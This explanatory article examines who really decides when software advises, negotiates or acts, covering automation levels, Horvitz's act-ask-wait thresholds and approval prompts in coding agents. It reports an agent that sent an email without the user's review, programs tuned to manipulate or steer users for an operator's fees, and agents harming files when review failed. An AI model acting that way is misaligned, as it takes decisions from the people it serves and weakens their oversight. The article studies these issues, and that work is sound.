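# Who decides when computers advise, negotiate and persuade: control and influence in mixed-initiative systems

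## What it means to decide when a computer takes part

A mixed-initiative system is a computer system in which both the human and the machine can start actions, ask questions or make proposals while they work on a shared task. Examples include a navigation program that suggests a new route mid-journey and a writing assistant that offers an unrequested sentence. In such systems, the person with the right to make a choice may not determine its outcome, although people usually assume that the one implies the other. When the computer holds more information than the human, selects the options on the screen, or bargains on the human's behalf, the human may make every choice while the program, or the company behind it, determines most of the results.

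### From tutoring programs to mixed initiative

The term "mixed-initiative" comes from computer-assisted instruction. Jiang and Arkin's robotics survey, *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, traces its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970. Conventional teaching programs of the time stored "frames" of text, questions and anticipated answers that a teacher had entered. Carbonell proposed replacing the frames with a network of facts, concepts and procedures, which a program could use both to generate its own questions and to answer the student's. Either side could therefore lead the conversation for a while, which is what he meant by a mixed-initiative dialogue.

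By the 1990s, interface designers were divided over who should lead, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* by Shneiderman and Maes (1997) presents both positions from two public debates held that year. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, can reverse each action, and see its effect within a tenth of a second. One of his examples plotted the cases of some 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Odd lines in the plot looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice in such a display. His argument also reflected a belief that people can take responsibility for their decisions when they see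 the whole field and control each step.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits, keep running while the user does other things, and act without waiting for a command. She argued that the web was too large and changed too fast for anyone to lay it out on a screen, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She compared the agent to a car mechanic, to whom the owner gives up control over the details as long as the car comes back in decent order. Even so, she held that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman also spoke of the feeling of being in control, but neither of them spent long on the possibility that users might feel in control when they were not.

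Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debates suggested. Maes thought that agents and direct manipulation complement each other, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms underneath an interface if users could still predict what the interface would do. A mishap at the second debate illustrates his concern. A colleague photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all the pictures were useless because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for giving poor instructions and partly blamed the photographer, but thought the manufacturer might also deserve some blame for a design without proper feedback.

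Two years later the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* printed three essays under the title *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. Marti Hearst's introduction presented the subject as a more productive way to frame the quarrel, in which human and computer should each contribute what they do best when it helps most. James Allen of the University of Rochester added in his essay that in the most general case the roles are "not determined in advance, but opportunistically negotiated" during the work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* for interweaving direct control with automation instead of choosing between them.

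*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes Horvitz's LookOut program, which reads an email the user has just opened and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and the costs and benefits of acting, LookOut does nothing, asks the user, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

### Initiative, decision right and effective control

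These definitions describe who contributes what, but not whose choice counts. The word "initiative" does not settle this, because researchers use it in several senses. Jiang and Arkin collect three from earlier work: control over the flow of a conversation, the power to carry out a task, and taking over a conversation by putting forward a goal. Ferguson and Allen (2007) define it as the ability to direct the group's behaviour. Jiang and Arkin set a stricter test, counting initiative as mixed only if each member of a team has the authority to step in and seize control from the other. Many robot systems fail this test because only the human can take over.

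The strict test makes sense for a rescue robot whose operator has gone days without sleep, but it builds authority into the meaning of initiative. It therefore cannot describe a common kind of program, one that starts almost everything but has permission to settle nothing. It is clearer to use "initiative" only for the first move, such as raising a question, beginning an action or making a proposal. A decision right is the recognised authority to make the choice that counts, whoever prepared it. Effective control is the degree to which a party's own judgement determines the outcome, whether or not that party holds the decision right. All three are present when LookOut schedules a single appointment. The program makes the first move, and the user has the right to save or discard the entry. If the user saves it without reading it, the program has effective control because its guess determines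 the details of the meeting.

Recent systems divide initiative and the right to decide in different ways. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a chat system in which the AI can suggest changes to how the record of a conversation is organised, such as moving a side topic onto its own branch. A suggestion takes effect only when the user approves it, so both sides have initiative but only the user has the right to decide. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot and its human partner discuss who should do which part of a job. Both can propose, accept or decline, so neither can assign work to the other without agreement. Neither design determines who has effective control. A Contextify user who approves every suggestion has handed effective control to the AI, even though the system's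 rules still give the user the right to decide.

Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) describe a related confusion in research on creative work with AI. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, they reviewed 134 papers and complain that the literature often conflates agency with control. They use "agency" for intentionally starting an action and having the sense of directing it towards a goal, and "control" for the concrete commands and settings a person uses to carry out an intention. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle who decides, because a person can have every command available and still use each one as the program suggests.

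### Formal and real authority

Economists had described the same separation inside firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They observe that shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. The paper models why the people with the right to refuse at each step so often approve instead.

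In the model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent (the subordinate) to look into several possible projects, of which at most one will go ahead. At the start the projects all look alike. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit B, and the agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit b, such as easier work or a better career. On average, the agent's favourite brings the principal αB, and the principal's favourite brings the agent βb. The numbers α and β, both above 0 and at most 1, measure how well each party's favourite serves the other. Each party then spends effort on finding out more. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, the agent has probability e, and a party who fails learns nothing. Some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

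Suppose that the principal keeps formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because αB is better than the zero she gets from inaction. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

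EB + (1 − E)eαB.

As an invented example, let E be 0.2, e be 0.9 and α be 0.6. The principal's judgement then determines the project in 20 per cent of cases and the agent's in 72 per cent, with no project in the other 8 per cent. Her expected profit is 0.632B, but it would fall to 0.2B if she approved only what she had checked herself, so she does well to rubber-stamp. Effective control has passed to the agent, although nobody has broken a rule and she has made no mistake.

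How much the principal checks also depends on the agent. She increases her effort until the burden of a little more equals (1 − αe)B. This quantity shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or closer to her in interests, so she checks less. Overload and urgency also reduce her checking because they make effort more burdensome. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved.

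Formal authority has some value even for a principal who knows nothing. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one project would harm her and the agent can prove which one it is. She can then withhold approval until he has ruled that project out. Her right to decide therefore lets her obtain information from him, provided that she can verify it.

The model is about employees, and only part of it applies to software. Much of the paper concerns how a boss's interference discourages a subordinate from making an effort, but a program does not work less hard because its user overrules it. Rubber-stamping requires only that one party knows more than the other and that their interests partly overlap. Both conditions are common between people and programs, and e is often close to 1 because a computer can easily look up a great deal.

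The principal in the model knows α, but a user of a company's program often has to guess it, and one who guesses too high will approve proposals that should have been checked. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping the boss become better informed only if β is greater than e, that is, only if what he gets from her favourite project outweighs his chance of getting his own way. This almost never holds when e is near 1. If the result extends to companies, the owner of a very well-informed program has a reason not to help its users become better informed, although reputation and law may give it reasons to do so.

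### A navigation program in three roles

A driver wants to cross a city quickly. Her navigation program has live traffic data that she lacks. The program's operator prefers some roads to others because it earns a fee for every car it sends along a certain motorway. Today the motorway takes 46 minutes and the river road takes 40.

In the first version, the program is an adviser. It recommends the motorway and the driver chooses, so she holds the decision right. If she has driven the river road every day for years, she ignores the recommendation and also has effective control. A visitor to the city doesn't know the roads well enough to judge the advice. She sensibly follows it, since on most days the program will do better than her guess. On this day, however, the operator's fee has determined the route, and she never notices that the trip takes six minutes longer.

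Much depends on how the program influences the driver. Displaying both travel times gives her information and leaves her to weigh it. Persuasion aims at a particular choice, as when the program recommends the motorway because it has fewer junctions, but she can consider the reason and refuse. Manipulation bypasses her judgement or exploits a weakness in it. A false countdown to the last exit, for instance, exploits her haste and gives her no true information about the roads. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins and whether it has to be hidden. Coercion penalises refusal, as when the program warns that guidance will stop for the rest of the journey if she takes the river road. In all four cases, the driver formally keeps the decision right.

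In the second version the same program steers an automated car, and it picks and changes the route without asking. Engineers grade such arrangements on scales of automation, the best known of which has ten levels. The driver is now a passenger, who made one decision, to hand over the choice of route, and keeps control of the destination and the off switch. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation": the agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. The principal will step in only when letting him continue would lose her more than stopping him. Once the car has passed the exit for the river road, turning back may take longer than the six minutes at stake, in which case even a passenger who knows what has happened will let the car drive on. The program still chooses the road, by a rule that the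 operator wrote.

In the third version, the motorway's owner bargains over the toll with each car, and the program bargains for the driver. Maes described a similar early system, Kasbah, in her debate with Shneiderman. Her group had tested this marketplace of buying and selling agents with 200 people. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and lower the price only near the end. These instructions form a mandate, the limits within which a negotiating agent may commit the person it represents.

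Our driver might likewise let the program pay up to six euros. She decides the limit and the program decides what to offer within it. The owner of the motorway can refuse, so no single party has the right to decide the whole outcome. The limit protects her from a toll of seven euros, but not from paying 5.90 when a tougher bargainer would have paid four. If the program's operator earns a fee for each car on the motorway, it has little reason to risk losing the deal by bargaining harder. She may even have chosen six euros because the program displayed it as the usual price.

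## Dividing the work in advance: levels of automation

In all three versions of the navigation program, someone decided before the driver started the engine what she would do and what the program would do. Engineers call this function allocation. They usually do it before a system is built, and many start from a list that is now 75 years old.

### What people and machines do better

The list appears in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. He and nine co-authors wanted a general answer to how to divide responsibility between people and machines, and they offered eleven statements. They judged humans better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising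 judgement. They judged the machines of the day better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that a designer should give each function to whichever side does it better.

In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) point out that Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list carefully. They compared people only with "present-day machines", warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and accepted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. The list's entry on long-term storage shows that the warning was sensible.

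By the list's reasoning, humans should make the decisions that need judgement only because they judge better than machines, so a machine with better judgement should take over those decisions. None of the eleven statements covers other reasons for giving someone the right to decide, such as having to live with the result.

Most critics have attacked the comparison itself. Jordan conceded in 1963 that the facts in the list were correct, but he and others thought that people and machines complement each other and that ranking them on a common scale misses this. Dekker and Woods went further in 2002 and denied that either side has fixed strengths. They argued that using a computer's strength changes what the human has to do and creates new human weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, to be judged by its simplicity, plausibility and range. They argue that it captures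 the main regularity, which is that people automate what machines do better. But they also say that such a theory explains allocations designers have already made and is not meant to guide new ones, although most engineers used the list for that purpose.

### Ten levels and one change of hands

Fitts's list assigns whole functions to either people or machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with work that the two share. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled machine with sensors and moving parts, here an underwater vehicle with a mechanical arm. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them, so it made sense to let a computer handle short parts of the job under human supervision.

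A system at their MIT laboratory could take a nut off a bolt. The computer decided when the nut was off, using a test that the operator had written. The operator first showed the arm where the nut was and set a force threshold. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the resistance exceeded the threshold, it treated the nut as still on the thread, let go and turned again.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report graded ways of dividing work between a person and a computer on a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworded the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and most researchers use their version. Neither version separately lists who has the right to decide at each level, but the descriptions imply it.

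| Level | What the computer does | Who holds the decision right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Human |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Human |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Human |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Human |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it in time | Human until the time runs out, then the computer |
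| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it selects the event for reporting | Computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human | Computer |

At levels 5 and 6, the computer chooses the action, but at level 5 it acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. Suppose the navigation program proposes 100 route changes in a month, and the driver looks at 30 of them and rejects six. At level 5, the car makes the 24 changes she approved. At level 6, it also makes the 70 she never looked at, for a total of 94, even though her judgement and the program's are the same in both cases. A tired or busy person loses control of far more decisions at level 6, and an operator who wants more cars on the motorway can gain a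 lot by replacing an approval button with a countdown.

A computer can gain effective control well before it gains the right to decide. At level 2 the driver sees every road, but at level 3 the program has discarded some, and if the river road is among them she will not choose it, although the choice is still formally hers. Levels 7 to 9 differ instead in what the human finds out afterwards, which affects her chance of correcting the computer next time but not the current decision. The ten levels therefore mix at least two quantities, and the steps between them have no fixed size.

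Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single level of automation may suit a single decision, but most systems do several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues divided this work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital might leave diagnosis entirely to software and the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor. To choose the level for each stage, the designer should first consider how each arrangement affects human performance, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

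The navigation program in its role as adviser has a mixed profile of this kind. It collects the positions of thousands of cars without asking anyone, which is about level 10 for acquiring information. It calculates travel times by itself and displays them, roughly level 7 for analysis. It recommends one route, level 4 for choosing, and the driver steers, level 1 for acting. (Sheridan and Verplank wrote their steps with decisions in mind, so the first two numbers take some goodwill.)

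Under this profile, the driver holds the decision right at the third stage, choosing a route, but the earlier stages can determine what she chooses. If the program's analysis adds seven minutes to the river road's 40, she will see 47 minutes against the motorway's 46 and freely choose the motorway. A regulator or a careful user would look for a loss of control at the third stage, where nothing has changed.

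### What more automation does to performance

Designers want to know how raising the level of automation affects the human. The evidence they encounter most often is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. This meta-analysis is also the main target of Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

Onnasch's group gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted both a later stage and a higher level within a stage as more automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the group ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed)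 to +1 (identical).

While the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it (average tau 0.51 over 16 experiments). When it failed and they had to do the task by hand, those who had had more automation tended to perform worse (average −0.34 over nine experiments). Awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Workload showed a weak downward trend (−0.24), but only six experiments found that more automation lightened the load, while four found no relation and two found that it made the work feel harder. Research on cars is similarly divided. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some experiments found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

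The damage seemed to be greatest at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the tau for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the tau for recovery fell to −0.90. Onnasch's group favoured the explanation that choosing actions themselves keeps people's understanding of the situation up to date. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to leave the human some part in selecting and carrying out actions. They found no middle level of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

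The −0.90 is less certain than it looks because, judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six appear to have measured recovery. Tau also describes only how consistently two rankings agree, so even a reliable −0.90 could occur when the loss of performance is small.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on a simulated weapon system, though its abstract gives few details. The computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot because of measured performance, which is a separate argument from the moral one.

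### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent two decades on realistic simulator studies, noticed that all but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. They looked at those four together with one of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale control room simulator. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved in one of the five experiments and worsened in another, while the other three showed no relation. Four of the five also measured awareness, which did not decline in any of them and improved in the nuclear experiment.

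They fairly conclude that there is little evidence for predictions from levels of automation in complex work, but their table doesn't show that the predictions are false there. Only one of the five experiments tested recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect. Onnasch's group had reported that participants' expertise did not change the trade-off, but with so few experts, this is weak evidence. Few studies have tested whether trained operators lose the ability to take over as automation increases.

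Experience in industry is stronger evidence against the ladder. A working group of the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off in many combinations, which cannot be ranked from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker whose technical section had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

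Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to a paper by David Kaber, who shares many of their doubts about the evidence but wants to refine the levels. By their account, he calls the levels handy, cites the six that the car industry's standards body has adopted for automated driving, and thinks it unwise to discard the best tool available without a replacement. They answer that after 65 years a theory should be able to predict something, and that the car standard leaves out features such as automatic emergency braking. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model in reply to Kaber, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of it can meet some of his concerns.

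The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the levels. Using them to describe who may do what requires no experiments, but using them to predict how a crew will perform does, and on prediction the critics have the stronger case for now.

### Work that cannot be shared out

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to the idea of allocation itself. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is the freedom to do it without permission or interference. In their view, function allocation, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction all concentrate on one or the other, and therefore on who should have which task. But in joint work, what each party does depends on what the other is doing. In an example they borrow from the linguist Herbert Clark, a musician who plays a piece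 alone and then in a duet is doing two different things, even if the notes are identical.

Designers should therefore begin with the points at which each party needs something from the other. A robot must be able to report its status if a human has to know it, and its navigation software must accept outside guidance if a human could help it find its way. Suppose our driver can see that the police have just closed the motorway slip road, but the traffic data don't show it yet. If the program only lets her approve or refuse a route, she can't tell it about the closure, and its next suggestion may send her to the same place.

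Johnson and colleagues allow that joint work requires some autonomy in each participant, since an agent that can do nothing alone burdens its team. Defenders of allocation have also conceded some of the critics' case. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination. De Winter and Dodou, however, reply to such critics that a model that tries to include everything loses its generality. Attention to interdependence improves what each side knows when team members disagree, but someone must still settle who may commit the team.

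### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, who had defended direct manipulation in the 1997 debates, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the ten levels have led designers to think of automation and human control as two ends of one line, so that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts them on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because there is no time to ask anyone. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano involve low automation and high human control, and people want it that way. A mousetrap is low on both. He recommends high levels of both for complex and poorly understood tasks, as when a surgical robot helps a surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. He also includes cameras among his examples of mature technology that people feel they operate themselves.

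He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had too much automation. Its MCAS flight control software relied on a single sensor, the user manual did not describe the software, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have interlocks that stop a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

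Shneiderman is right that a whole device can combine high human control with high automation, because it involves many decisions. A camera can set the focus while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. The four stages already allow for something similar, though he thinks they still present full automation as the goal. For one decision at one moment, however, control and automation still trade off. If the driver chooses one road and the program selects another, the car can take only one of them. Combining high control with high automation therefore depends on who picked the decisions that the human keeps. Shneiderman's test is whether people think of themselves as operating the device. This measures a feeling of control, which people can still have when a program leaves out the river road.

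### Scales for language-model agents

Researchers still use the old ten-step scale. Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, reviewed twenty years of systems in which people and software analyse data together, and graded the automation on that scale. They also recall a scheme that Riley proposed in 1989, which fits the newest systems rather well. It has one axis for how much a machine knows and another for how much authority it has to act.

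A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal through a series of steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running code. Two scales for such agents appeared in 2025. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues grade agents by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model selects which branch of the program to follow, chooses which tools to use, and determines whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up more control.

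In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work; a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences; an approver, whom it asks only at risky or difficult points; and finally an observer, who can watch and press an emergency stop. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. Riley makes the same distinction, which also matches the one between self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

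The new scales describe a whole run of work, while Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a single decision. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one request, and no single level of the older scale covers them all. A coding agent that asks before deleting a database, but installs software libraries without asking and reports them afterwards, is at level 5 for the first action and level 7 for the second. Its user is an approver, who has the full right to decide on any action the agent submits to her. The developer may fix in advance which actions need her approval, or the agent may decide case by case, and an agent that classes a deletion as routine will not ask her about it.

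## When the computer should act, ask or wait

A coding agent that asks its user about some actions and not others needs a rule for deciding when to ask. Horvitz published such a rule in 1999 for LookOut, his program for scheduling meetings from email. Each time the user opens a message, LookOut compares the likely value of acting, asking and waiting, so the division of control between user and program can change with each message.

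### From a guess to an action

LookOut estimates what the user wants with a text classifier, which Horvitz trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. For each new message, the classifier computes p(G|E), the probability that the user has the goal G given the evidence E, here the text of the message. To keep learning, LookOut stores a message as another relevant example if the user opens the calendar soon after reading it.

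The probability alone doesn't determine what to do. A 60 per cent chance that someone wants a meeting may justify opening a calendar window, but not emailing ten colleagues. Horvitz therefore gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. There are four outcomes, because the program either acts or waits and the user either wants the action or doesn't. With p standing for p(G|E), the expected utilities are

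acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted).

On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines, and the threshold p* is the point where they cross. To find it, let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't want it, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The two lines meet where pB = (1 − p)C, so

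p* = C / (B + C).

If B and C are both positive, acting is better above p* and waiting is better below it. When the harm from a mistake equals the benefit of help, p* is 0.5. When the harm is nine times the benefit, p* is 0.9.

In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Waiting is worth 0.3 if she wants one, since she can still open the calendar herself, and 0.9 if she doesn't. Then B is 0.7, C is 0.9, and p* is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56.

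### Asking as a third option

A question takes a moment of the user's time, so asking is usually worth less than acting when she wants the appointment. When she doesn't want it, a question usually annoys her less than an unwanted appointment. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The expected utility is then 0.7 + 0.1p for asking, 0.9 − 0.6p for waiting and p for acting. Waiting and asking are equal when p is 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, and asking and acting are equal when p is 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. The program should wait when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.78, and act when it is higher. At the old threshold of 0.56, acting and waiting are each worth 0.56, while asking is worth 0.76.

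Changes in the user's situation move these thresholds. Horvitz points out that waiting becomes more costly for a user in a hurry, and that an unwanted action does more harm to a user who is deep in other work. The table applies both ideas to the example and adds an action that nobody can undo. (Some numbers fall below zero, which does no harm because the thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between utilities.)

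| Situation | What changes in the example | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| User in a hurry | Waiting when she wants help falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| User deep in other work | An unwanted action falls from 0 to −0.5; asking falls to 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Action that nobody can undo | An unwanted action falls from 0 to −9 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

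If questions become burdensome enough, the program should never ask. For example, if the values for asking in the third row fell to 0.5 and 0.4, the program would do best to wait below 0.67 and act above it.

LookOut also makes its mistakes less disruptive. If it can't find a definite time in a message, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user. It waits longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz's timing studies showed that people want more time to read them first. When a user ignores a question, the program withdraws it.

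### Who sets the numbers

Whoever chooses the utilities also chooses which decisions reach the user. LookOut came with default values, but users could replace them or type in the two thresholds directly. They could also run it in a manual mode, which displayed a red tick whenever the program would otherwise have acted, so they could check when it would act before letting it do more on its own. The user still had to save each appointment, so she kept the decision right even above the upper threshold. An agent that sends the invitation itself takes over that right above the same threshold.

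A vendor can set the utilities in its own favour. Suppose it earns a fee for every meeting booked, and gives an unwanted appointment a utility of 0.5 instead of 0. The expected utility of acting becomes 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, and the program now acts when p is at least 0.50 instead of 0.78. At a probability of 0.6, the program acts even though, by the user's own utilities, asking is worth 0.76 and acting only 0.60. Its estimates of what she wants are as accurate as before, so she would have to see the utilities or count unwanted appointments to discover the change.

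Even accurate probabilities cover only the outcomes that somebody thought of. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, object that mixed-initiative systems regulate who acts within a task but take its goals and measures of success as given. A program can then assign a high probability using a poor model of what matters. LookOut's classifier only separated messages for which the user would want the calendar from those for which she wouldn't. It may correctly estimate a 0.95 probability that she wants the calendar, and open it, even when her best reply to an invitation is to ask why anyone needs a meeting. The objection limits what the rule can do but doesn't make it wrong where the task is clear. Kaur and colleagues themselves say that by asking clarifying questions, systems bring out wishes that users had not put into words.

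Users seem to like setting the threshold themselves, at least in a puzzle. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people played Rush Hour, in which the player slides cars aside to free a red one. Each puzzle started with a budget of three dollars, which fell by one cent every second and by five cents for every move the computer made. A third of the participants had no help, a third could press a button for it, and the rest chose beforehand how many seconds of inactivity would trigger help and how many moves the computer would then make.

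Inactivity was reasonable evidence that people wanted help. The pause before they pressed the button was typically longer than about 92 per cent of their other pauses on the same puzzle. The timer group thought better of the AI than the button group did, although the two groups did about equally well. Both wasted fewer moves than the people without help but got no further, and the timer group finished with less money. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences in performance. The help came from a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, so nobody had to guard against bad moves.

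### Regret over a good email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated how much they wished the agent had asked before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the email task and at least 3.80 for each of the others.

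All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the content was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets that the agent did something she would not have authorised, even if it did it well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

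That student's instruction puts the probability of the goal close to 1, so on the ordinary numbers the agent was right to act. One explanation is that the goal was narrower than it looked. The student wanted to send an email, but not necessarily this one, and even 97 per cent certainty is below the table's threshold for an irreversible action. Another explanation is that people value being asked. If asking is worth more than acting even when the user wants the action, then asking is the better choice at every probability and there is no upper threshold. Horvitz's method can represent such a preference, but his typical case assumes that acting is worth more than asking when the user wants the action.

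High stakes alone did not produce the reaction. When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, a mistake could have hurt the student's grade, yet the wish for approval averaged only 2.40. In that task the agent only named the file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that students reacted to the email because it was irreversible and another person would see it. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways and that everyone did the five tasks in the same order. The email task also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work. The students were also reacting to a single occasion, in a 45-minute session, when the agent did not ask first.

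### The hundredth permission prompt

Programmers who use coding agents can face hundreds of permission prompts in a session, each of which halts the agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In Horvitz's terms, the agent asked about these actions even when it was almost certain that the user wanted them.

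Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the designs in use and finds that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not convey what the command would do to the files (a report could fall into both groups). Some users escape the prompts by choosing "YOLO mode", a nickname for the setting that allows every action without asking.

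Users hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), based on the company's own usage records, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

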